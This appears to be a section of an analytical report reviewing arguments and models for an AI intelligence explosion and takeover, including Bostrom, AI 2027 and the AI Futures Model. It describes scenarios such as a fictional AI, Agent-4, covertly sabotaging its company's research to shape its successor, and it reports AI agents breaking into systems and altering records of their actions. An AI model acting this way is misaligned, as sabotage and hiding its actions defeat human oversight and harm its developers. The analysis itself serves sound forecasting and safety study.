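Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the path to superintelligence into three steps. First, people build a machine as intelligent as an average human. Soon afterwards, someone extends the method to build one more intelligent than any human. Such machines then design better successors until one exceeds the best human by as much as the best human exceeds a mouse.

The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. The argument only needs the thesis to hold for one kind of system, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

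The thesis sets no length for a generation. At one a month, 49 generations take about four years, and at one a year, about half a century. Chalmers adds that these systems will probably run on hardware much faster than a brain. He allows decades for the last step, although he wouldn't find "within years" unreasonable. He therefore defends a large gain and leaves its timing mostly open. In Jones's equation, the thesis amounts to an r of at least 1 under full automation if every generation takes equally long. If later generations can take longer, the thesis can be true with a lower r, and progress then slows even though each system designs a proportionately better one.

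Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, so that intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. He answers that a 10% gain would more likely bring breakthroughs that lead to an even larger gain in the next generation. As evidence, he says the difference between Alan Turing and an average person in their ability to design machines was relatively small, but Turing helped to produce the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing of importance.

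Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still much worse at designing computers, so the example concerns design ability, not intelligence. Chalmers has an answer to the second point, because he restates his argument for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. But Thorstad also notes that Turing's machines couldn't design anything, so the example doesn't support the restated argument either. The objection about a single early observation stands. On the scale, the step rates as "argued".

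Chalmers also argues that even if returns diminish, a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. The calculations with a tenfold initial jump support this, since a slowing loop still produced nine doublings in 11 months.

Chalmers is more careful than many later writers about which abilities would improve. A feedback loop that improves programming ability might not bring a matching improvement in the ability to solve social problems or wage war. He suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion interesting, partly because a system that is poor at a task may still be good at building other systems that can do it. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people or the AI systems themselves might decide not to build the next system.

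### Tools that make better tools

Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim in 2008. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes it as a typical premise of fast-takeoff arguments: after a critical point, "self-improvement reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less". In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson challenged this view in a long series of blog posts. He and Yudkowsky called such rapid self-improvement "foom", and they debated it again in person in 2011.

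Hanson based his objection on the history of innovation, in which most economic progress has come from a great many small improvements made in many places, and very little from a few deep insights held by one team. He expected AI to develop in the same way. An intelligent system would need a large stock of knowledge and specialised methods, which many groups would build, trade and copy from one another. One project could get somewhat ahead, but it could hardly go from obscurity to ruling the world in weeks while the others made no progress.

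To show that self-improvement alone doesn't change this, Hanson imagined a company that makes tools for making tools. Its founders tell investors that it will soon outgrow the world economy because each new tool helps it make the next. Few investors would believe them. Hanson compared the company with the work of Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of personal computing who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would improve toolmaking. Engelbart's ideas were valuable and spread widely, but his laboratory didn't take over the computer industry.

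Hanson thought that machines able to replace human workers might make the whole economy double in weeks or months, as farming and industry had each sped up growth in the past. He objected less to the speed of the loop than to the idea that a single system or project would benefit from it alone.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. Better software helped the engineers with part of their work but didn't change the brains that did the hard thinking. An AI system that redesigned its own way of thinking would improve the thinking itself. Yudkowsky also pointed to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains have much the same design, and evolution had little time to make them differ, but only humans build rockets. If a modest change in a brain can matter that much, one project might find a similarly important change to a machine.

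The record since then supports Hanson on how AI progress happens. Companies improved language models with huge amounts of human writing and thousands of separate refinements, and several companies have stayed close to the leader. One of them could still gain a large lead if it made many small improvements quickly and rivals couldn't copy them in time. Hanson's objection now depends on how fast methods spread between companies that have begun to keep them secret.

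Yudkowsky had earlier asserted the fast loop, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he argued for it. He proposed that each side of the debate write down a curve for its expected return on investment and say which versions of that curve the historical record would rule out. He called the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He discussed evidence including human evolution, Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) and the progress of chess programs.

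One of Yudkowsky's arguments draws on evolution. Human ancestors' brains kept getting larger over millions of years, although a larger brain uses more energy. He infers that the benefit of extra brain size must have been rising, probably because better "wiring" made each addition more useful, but he warns against using brain size to calculate how intelligence scales. If he is right, improvements in hardware and software made each other more valuable, and returns did not collapse on the way from ape to human. But brains improved through natural selection, and a slightly better brain didn't make the next mutation arrive any sooner, so this is evidence about the returns on a better brain and not about how fast a loop would run.

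The report therefore defends premise 3 in words and calls for the model that would test it. Yudkowsky hoped economists would take up the problem, and to some extent they have, in the work based on Jones's equation. But that work mostly describes a growing number of AI workers, while Yudkowsky asked about growing intelligence. As late as August 2026, Ord described modelling an actual intelligence explosion as "an important gap".

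### Speed as a fraction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced many readers to the takeover argument. Thorstad sets out its central equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. If a system does its own design work and its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, then its intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort to gain the next unit.

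In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These numbers follow if people alone would have doubled the system's intelligence every 18 months, and if the system starts by contributing as much design effort as they do. The time needed to reach I times the starting intelligence is then

18 × log₂(2I / (1 + I)) months

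This is a model, so Bostrom ranks above Chalmers on the scale. But he expects a takeoff to last either minutes to days or months to years, and his example supports only the slower range. A takeoff within days needs a much faster starting pace than the one he takes from history.

The weak point is the assumption about recalcitrance, which Bostrom defends with Moore's law. He supposes that design effort stays roughly constant while a system's capacity doubles every 18 months, which "entails recalcitrance declining as the inverse of system power". Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, citing the 18-fold rise in chip research between 1971 and 2014. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* similarly argues that the falling costs behind Moore's law came with fast-growing production and with help from progress in other industries.

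Thorstad is right about the history, but his correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than he suggests. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, which is true of the effort per doubling, but Bostrom's equation uses the effort per unit. Over those four decades, chip density rose about a millionfold, so the industry gained about a million times as many units a year with 18 times the effort. The effort per unit therefore fell about 58,000-fold, whereas Bostrom's assumption implies a millionfold fall. Even with the smaller fall, the equation gives singular growth if design effort rises in proportion to density. The r of about 5 for chips, calculated earlier from the same data, leads to the same conclusion.

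Thorstad's better objection is that transistors aren't intelligence. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and protein folding. Suppose that each doubling of transistor density adds one equal step of intelligence. Over 20 steps, the research effort needed for the next step rose 18-fold. If research effort grows with intelligence and only doubles over those 20 steps, each step comes to take nine times as long, and the loop slows down. But the loop speeds up if research effort grows with the number of AI workers the chips can run, which rises a millionfold. Bostrom's argument doesn't distinguish these cases because it uses a single quantity, "intelligence".

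Bostrom also gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A company might find quick improvements after it first copies a human brain in software, feed a system the whole Library of Congress, or buy better hardware. Thorstad finds all three plausible but insufficient, because each would produce a burst of progress that might soon end. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight in software could produce superintelligence, or that a system with enough general reasoning ability could suddenly improve itself. Thorstad says these suggestions restate the hope they are supposed to support. They are possible, but Bostrom gives no evidence that they are likely.

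Bostrom thus defends acceleration and a very large gain, but the value he uses for the crucial quantity doesn't fit the data he cites. He relies on this result later in the book, where fast growth lets one project gain a decisive lead before rivals can respond.

### A decade of progress in a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote his essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024, after language models had made the loop seem much less remote. He forecasts that automated researchers could end up "compressing a decade of algorithmic progress (5+ OOMs) into ≤1 year". An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. He puts the existing trend at half an OOM a year, so five in one year would be ten times as fast.

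He expects the labour to come from the equivalent of 100 million researchers, running on the chips he thought companies would have by about 2027. He treats this as roughly a millionfold increase in research effort but predicts a pace only ten times as high, which allows for a lot of duplicated work and shortages. If each doubling of labour raised the pace by a factor of 1.23, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a millionfold increase would raise it about 60-fold.

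Aschenbrenner also answers the main objections. He expects much the same remedies for scarce experimental compute as Forethought does, such as smaller experiments and fewer bugs. Tasks that are hard to automate might delay the explosion, but he doesn't expect them to prevent it. In reply to the objection that ideas get harder to find, he argues that a millionfold increase in research labour is far more than the field has needed to keep progress steady in the past. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if automation supplied just enough labour to maintain the old pace.

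That is a good argument for a jump in pace, but it doesn't show that the jump would last through a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. In Jones's equation, if r is exactly 1, a tenfold pace stays tenfold, and five OOMs take a year, as Aschenbrenner says. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1, r is 0.7, the pace falls as ideas get harder to find, and the same gain takes nearly nine years. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.43, r is again 0.7, but the gain takes a little over two years. A larger jump would shorten all of these times in proportion. These values are only illustrations, but the forecast depends on λ and β, and Aschenbrenner's verbal argument gives no basis for choosing them.

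On the scale, the step counts as argued, with unusually concrete numbers. Aschenbrenner defends automation, a large speed-up and a large gain. His conclusion depends less on self-sustaining acceleration, because a sustained tenfold increase in pace is enough for it. He doesn't address whether that pace could be sustained with a fixed supply of chips.

### Starting from superintelligence

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the best-known recent takeover argument, and it relies on the loop much less than Yudkowsky's earlier work. Its thesis is that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This can be true whether superintelligence arrives through a week of self-improvement or 20 years of ordinary research.

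Most of the book concerns what happens after the condition is met. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose the systems' aims precisely, that a superintelligence would pursue aims nobody intended, and that people couldn't stop it. These claims concern premises 5 and 6 and the aims of AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares at most assert that the loop would be fast, and their thesis would hold without that claim. In their illustrative story, an AI system escapes from its developer and gathers resources before it makes itself much more intelligent.

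Speed still matters to one part of their case. They say that people will have only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on the first one that could win a conflict with humanity. This argument is more convincing the further that system is from the last one people could safely test. If capability rises gradually, developers can practise on systems almost as capable as the dangerous one, but a loop that packs years of progress into the time between two releases would remove most of that practice. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that even a small increase past the dangerous level is fatal if nobody knows where that level is. That reply could hold without a fast loop, but only if the failures of weaker systems give too little warning.

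The loop's speed also affects when governments would have to act. The two authors want governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence. That agreement has to be in place before the loop starts if the loop takes weeks, while a decade would give governments time to react to what they see.

### Undersupported or implausible

Thorstad criticizes what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Premise 4 of the takeover argument is a weaker claim, so his five reasons for doubting the hypothesis may have less force against the premise.

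Thorstad begins with the burden of proof, arguing that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to raise intelligence a thousandfold, and even a doubling every two years would take 20. Software has a faster baseline. At Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months, training efficiency rises a thousandfold in under four years without any acceleration. Efficiency is not intelligence, so this lowers the burden of proof but doesn't remove it. A reader commenting on a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper adds that economic growth has accelerated over the very long run, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. The failed population forecast is a reason to be cautious about such patterns.

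Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problem itself, so AI researchers would face it too. That is correct, but new drugs don't add researchers the way better algorithms do, so his examples can't show whether r exceeds 1.

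Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, and says that a single one would be enough to halt an explosion. But in his own example only a tenth of the process can't be sped up, which still allows ten years of progress in one year. Luuk makes the objection more exact with a model in which a more intelligent system picks promising hypotheses more often, but each test takes as long as before. A system that picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time, and otherwise chooses at random, can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. When tests took 100 times as long, as they might in a laboratory, even a system that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. The model doesn't let intelligence shorten a test or replace it with calculation, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error. His result therefore counts more against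 sudden advances in weapons or biotechnology than against a loop in software.

Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, energy use has become a problem, and chip factories cost billions. These limits will slow hardware progress. But a loop that improves software on existing chips doesn't need smaller transistors, and we can only guess at its limit.

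The fifth reason is the gap between computing power and performance, which is also a problem for Bostrom's argument. If exponential growth in computing brings only linear gains, then exponential growth in intelligence would require computing to grow faster than exponentially. This is a serious problem for anyone who predicts machines a thousand times as intelligent as people, because nobody has said what that would mean. It matters little for a claim stated in years of progress, because AI systems that advance in one year as far as they would have advanced in ten reach the same level whether the scale is linear or logarithmic.

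Thorstad requires sustained growth because the hypothesis predicts a break in human history. According to the forum discussion, brief acceleration would look like the growth of world population since 1800, which is impressive but hardly a break. Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is just as strict, since growth counts as an explosion only if its rate keeps rising without limit as technology improves. A takeover argument doesn't need sustained growth if a burst of progress lasts long enough to produce a system that can disable its rivals.

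This is the basis of the best reply to Thorstad. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly treats rapid, dangerous gains as credible while conceding that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. Both replies give up Bostrom's timescale of minutes or hours but keep what premise 4 requires, if the weaker gain is still large enough to exceed people's ability to respond.

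Thorstad shows that Chalmers and Bostrom don't give enough evidence for the growth they predict, but he sometimes treats this gap as a reason to think their conclusion is false. The abstract of his working paper (Thorstad 2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" fits his argument, whereas "implausible" would require evidence that returns are too low or that limits are close. Yet the published paper also says that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and neither the history of drug research nor the mistakes in Bostrom's argument can show that.

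*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites the estimates by Erdil and colleagues and accepts that returns may be high enough for software to grow hyperbolically, but describes the evidence as inconclusive.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also use a mathematical model and published values of r. A reader of Kirk-Giannini's draft found that it gave r for linear programming as 1.51, but the table it cited had 1.077. Kirk-Giannini agreed that the number was wrong and said he had meant to use a simpler estimate from the same table, 1.66. The same reader questioned the assumption that twice as many copies of an AI researcher do twice as much research, since identical copies bring no new ideas, training or background. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies could retrain and think of new ideas, and that a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates,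 while copies of a talented researcher stay as good as the original. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but expected a company staffed entirely by copies of one person to share all of that person's blind spots.

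## Takeover arguments that come with a model

Other writers have tried to estimate how fast AI would improve once it automates AI research before describing what would follow. Their models show which numbers matter, but many of those numbers are guesses, and the takeover stories also depend on events that the models leave out.

### Davidson's model of partial automation

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was the first detailed model of a period in which AI systems do some of the research and people do the rest. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks. He used the human brain to estimate how much training a system would need to do all of them, and forecast how much less it would need to do 20% of them. As effective compute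 rises from the lower level to the higher, AI systems take over more tasks and research speeds up. An equation like Jones's then calculates how much the research effort improves software.

How much warning people get depends largely on how much more effective compute full automation takes than 20% automation. If it takes ten times as much, the transition lasts at most a year at the recent growth rate of tenfold a year. If it takes 10,000 times as much, people have up to four years to see research speeding up.

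Davidson treated the period after full automation separately. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports that he gave a 65% chance that software progress would then accelerate without more chips. If it did, his median estimate of the gain in effective compute was 100- to 1,000-fold, or two to three years of progress at a rate of tenfold a year.

With Davidson's original inputs, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and updated inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Newer models have largely replaced his. Epoch AI's GATE extends his model to the whole economy, but investment drives software research in GATE, so better software doesn't directly enlarge the research effort. GATE also caps software improvement at 10,000-fold by default, whereas Davidson allowed a trillionfold. For the period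 after full automation, Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses a median r of 1.2, down from Davidson's 2022 best guess of 2.

### The four milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (April 2025) is a detailed story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its research during 2027, and by the end of the year its AI systems are far more capable than people and no longer share the company's aims. A supplement, the takeoff forecast, gives the argument for this speed.

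For each of four milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means the company makes as much software progress in one week as its staff would make in five weeks without AI. They also estimate how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Years to the next milestone for people alone | Median date | Date in the story |
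|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best engineer at coding, but faster and in many copies | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of zero | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: as far above the best researcher as two steps from median to best | 250 | 95 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
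| Superintelligence: far better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | none | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The multiplier rises gradually from one milestone to the next. As it rises from 25 to 250, the 19 years in the second row shrink to about four months. The ranges around these medians are very wide. The 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years of human work, and the interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

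Kokotajlo and Lifland get the first multiplier by multiplying several guesses. They suppose fast, cheap coding would let a company concentrate its chips on one urgent project at a time, which might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments and less wasted compute might each contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. They then allow for a small loss because copies of one system share the same blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they lower to 5.

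They tried three methods for the second multiplier. The first, a similar list of guesses, gave 417, the figure mentioned earlier for systems that match the best researchers. They thought it "feels too high" and did not use it. The second began with a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies and concluded that staff who thought 30 times as fast would make progress seven times as fast. The poll's 60% would have given about 14 instead of seven. Starting from seven, they allowed for more copies, greater ability and less diversity, and reached 26. The third started from the same interviews with five researchers that Davidson and Houlden used, and gave 24.

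Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the last two methods agreed so well, and settled on 25. But the methods aren't fully independent, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The multiplier of 250 is also based on this survey. The median respondent thought that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the best researcher's judgement about experiments instead of the median researcher's. Two such steps multiply progress about tenfold, which raises 25 to 250. The last multiplier, 2,000, extends the same reasoning, with a reduction for diminishing returns. Both of these higher values are for systems better than any existing researcher, and both are extrapolated from eight people's opinions of their colleagues.

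### Changing one guess

The 19 years in the table depend on one earlier estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that people would have done about ten years of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI systems matched OpenBrain's median researcher. They guess that people would then need another five years to reach a superhuman AI researcher. Total research would have grown 1.5-fold, from 10 to 15 years.

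By definition, the next gap is twice as large on a ratio scale, so total research has to grow 1.5-fold twice, from 15 to about 34 years, which takes 19 more years. If the guess were ten years instead of five, total research would first double, from 10 to 20 years, and then have to quadruple, from 20 to 80, which would take 60 more years instead of 19. Ten years is well within Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range of one to 25.

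The table follows this change through to superintelligence, using their central values for everything else and leaving the first gap at four months.

| | Guess of 5 years | Guess of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| From superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, people alone | 19 years | 60 years |
| The same gap with AI help | 4 months | 11 months |
| From there to superintelligence, people alone | 80 years | 560 years |
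| The same gap with AI help | 2 months | 11 months |
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | May 2029 |

The full simulation draws its inputs from wide ranges, so its medians differ somewhat from these central values. Doubling one guess lengthens the estimate from nine months to more than two years. The loop is self-sustaining in both columns. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate returns to research effort of about 4 with the first guess and 2.3 with the second.

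### What the story needs from the forecast

In the story, a system called Agent-4 develops its own aims in late 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that Agent-4 doesn't escape because an escaped AI system might get caught and would have to manage without the company's resources. Agent-4 instead keeps working for OpenBrain and sabotages its research so that the next generation serves Agent-4's aims rather than the company's.

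This plan depends on premise 1, since Agent-4 can corrupt its successor only because AI systems do the research. A fast loop makes the plan more likely to succeed because people have only months to find the sabotage. But in the story, OpenBrain catches its systems sabotaging safety research, then tries and fails to train the behaviour out. An extra year and a half would help only if the company used it to slow down or find a better method.

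The team modelled only how fast the systems would improve, but the takeover in the story also requires Agent-4 to have harmful aims. Lifland says that this part mostly reflects what the team already believed, and that he is "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well.

OpenBrain's lead over its rivals is another assumption. The team began writing in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and Lifland now expects a closer race. He thinks this would narrow the gap between secret and public systems and make it somewhat harder for one group to gain all the power. It could also make the companies less willing to slow down.

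### What the later model changed

Lifland revised AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, the separate supplement that forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, in May 2025 after feedback. At the end of that year, the team replaced both supplements with the AI Futures Model. With Lifland's inputs, the new model's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2031, five years later than the median from the most similar version of the old model.

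About two of those five years come from a lower estimate of how much AI helps before the superhuman coder arrives. The old estimate was too high partly because the team had assumed that if AI doubled research output, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the help lasted. In Jones's equation, the extra growth fades because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for another year, the inclusion of experimental compute for another, and revised values for other inputs for the last. AI Futures Project says these corrections changed its views more than new evidence did.

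The error doesn't affect the gaps in the takeoff forecast in the same way, because the years of human work there already include diminishing returns, and the multiplier compares people with and without AI at the same stage of progress.

For the period after full automation, the new model centres on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. A researcher with twice the taste gets twice as much from the same chips. Coding matters less because experiments soon limit the pace of research. Lifland recalls that even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15-fold in the model.

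Research effort, meaning experiments weighted by their value, adds up to a research stock. The stock has to grow by a factor of 10^β for software efficiency to rise tenfold. That tenfold rise improves taste, which raises research effort by a factor of 10^M. If M is larger than β, better taste can sustain the loop and progress accelerates. This is the condition r × h > 1 from the earlier sections, with λ set to 1 and M in place of h.

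In the median case, M is too small to make the doublings shorter. Each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r × h of about 0.8. In the old model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the new simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the old model. The fast loop was previously the central forecast, and it now occurs in a substantial minority of cases.

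Superintelligence could still follow quickly, because in the new model the company can also buy more chips and keep improving its coding. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of coding being fully automated, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design and manufacturing.

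### The forecasts in 2026

The group's dates have since moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone, which is weaker than the superhuman coder, is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

The original model dated this milestone by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. People disagree widely about what length would be enough, so a later update added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up engineers. For the speed-up method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up.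 The speed-up minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

AI Futures Project found that all three methods gave similar dates, and took this as somewhat encouraging. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the speed-up method before he set his. The group also compared real events with *AI 2027* and estimated that progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the story.

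The agreement between the methods supports a date for automated coding, which is part of premise 1. It doesn't show how the loop behaves afterwards. For that period, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made two changes with opposite effects. The model now includes the time needed to train a new system before its improvements can help research, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI systems gain research taste, because of an evaluation by a new organisation, P-Zero Research. That evaluation wasn't yet public when a reader asked where to find it.

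The estimate matters because Lifland and Kokotajlo, who built the model together, disagree about it by enough to change the answer. Lifland now sets the rate at which AI systems gain taste at 2.3, and Kokotajlo sets it at 3. M is proportional to this rate, so if r × h were 0.8 with Lifland's value, it would be just above 1 with Kokotajlo's. The loop would then fade without more chips under Lifland's value but sustain itself under Kokotajlo's.

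Their wider forecasts differ less from the original story than these revisions might suggest. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not delay it. Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, expects a slower rise. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that less than a year will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge work from AI that clearly surpasses the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and a 50% chance that the gap will be less than four years.

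### Criticisms and answers

AXRP interviewer Daniel Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same past data and get 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland accepted that this problem is unavoidable until forecasters agree on which trend to extend and what its values mean. He said that in the original timelines model, the team set the number that makes the trend bend upwards to 0.9 because that seemed reasonable.

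Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett objected more specifically that r is probably near or below 1 once experiments and data are counted, and that even if it started higher it would soon fall, leaving an efficiency gain of less than tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that their own estimate of r was higher. But their estimate of 4 came from the guess of five years of human work, so it is weak evidence against Erdil and Barnett. Their better argument was that Davidson hadn't raised r enough when he doubled it to allow for abilities that older algorithms might never reach with any amount of compute. Nobody has measured how large that adjustment should be, however. The AI Futures Model's median case has since moved some way towards the critics' view.

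Kokotajlo and Lifland also answer the argument from Amdahl's law, that if a task takes a tenth of researchers' time and can't be sped up, it limits the overall speed-up to tenfold. They reply that an AI system could choose much better experiments, so that each one achieves more even if it takes as long to run. This is correct, but a large multiplier then requires taste in choosing experiments to improve far beyond the human range. They think there is room for at least a 1,000-fold improvement, because they see no sign that the best researchers are near a limit. If taste could improve only tenfold, the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 would be hard to reach on a fixed stock of chips.

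The old takeoff forecast counts as modelled on the four-level scale, and its replacement is partly estimated. The team sets β by fitting the simulation to AI progress since the early 2010s, and bases the growth of taste partly on how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range at other tasks. Kokotajlo still trusts the model's takeoff speeds less than its dates. He wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about its inputs, and that he expected little new evidence within a year.

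| Model | Estimated from data | Expert judgement | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Past gains in algorithmic efficiency | Distance from 20% to full automation | The brain is a fair guide to the training needed |
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | Almost nothing beyond small surveys | Multipliers and years of human work | Superhuman coder in March 2027; no extra training compute |
| AI Futures Model | β; speed at which AI passes through the human range | Spread of taste among researchers; requirement for an automated coder | Data keep up with algorithms; chip research isn't automated; no government slows progress |
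| Chan and colleagues' 17-month example | r from counts of papers; current doubling time | Whether existing estimates of r are too high or too low | Full automation; research labour grows in proportion to efficiency; no other bottleneck |

### Three harms that need different speeds

Chan and colleagues make a more cautious argument than *AI 2027*. They claim only that an explosion is possible, but they argue that the damage could be extreme and that governments should prepare because they would have no time to do so once it began. A model can support this kind of argument by showing that an explosion is consistent with what is known, even if it can't show that one is likely.

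Chan and colleagues' review of the evidence supports about that much. They find that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion. On the other four obstacles (compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes), they find the evidence mixed, indirect or missing. An explosion needs all five obstacles to be weak enough. If each had a 70% chance of being weak enough, independently of the others, the chance for all five would be about 17%. Chan and colleagues give no such probability, and the obstacles may well be related, but an explosion can be unlikely even if no single obstacle is known to rule it out.

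In a summary for policymakers, Chan and colleagues say the loop could overcome obstacles "such as diminishing returns to research labor and hard-to-automate tasks". The summary leaves out the mixed evidence on compute and the lack of evidence on slow processes, so it makes the case sound stronger than the paper does.

The paper describes three harms, which depend on the loop to different degrees. The table compares them for a company whose pace doubles and then stays constant, so that efficiency doubles every 2.25 months instead of every 4.5.

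| Harm | What causes it | Effect of a doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| Less time to adapt | Dangerous abilities arrive before defences | Five years of warning become two and a half |
| Loss of oversight | AI systems do work that people used to do and check | Less time to check, but the main cause is automation |
| Weaker checks on power | One actor gets far ahead of the others | A three-month lead grows from 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold |

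The first harm needs only a moderate speed-up. If legal and physical safeguards take three years to build, they are ready in time for an ability that is five years away. If AI progress doubles in pace, the ability arrives in two and a half years and the safeguards are six months late. Self-sustaining acceleration would make them later still, but the harm doesn't require it. The order of events matters too, since a model with dangerous biological knowledge does more harm if it arrives before developers know how to prevent its misuse.

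Loss of oversight depends least on speed, since it follows from automation itself. Chan and colleagues report that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Long before any intelligence explosion, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to alter the records of what they had done. Faster automated research would give people less time to notice such behaviour between one generation of systems and the next.

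The third harm depends most on a fast loop when a state or company has to turn a small lead into a decisive one. A 2.5-fold advantage in efficiency may not be enough, unlike the hundredfold advantage that comes with a tenfold pace. Chan and colleagues also warn that a rival might attack first because it expects the leader to pull away. That danger depends on what governments believe about the loop, so war could start even if the fast-loop premise is false.

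The paper's proposals also differ in how much their usefulness depends on rapid capability gain. Outside auditors and isolated computer networks would help with oversight at any speed, but a limit on how much capabilities may rise within a set period is useful mainly if they would otherwise rise very fast.

### Seizing power with AI

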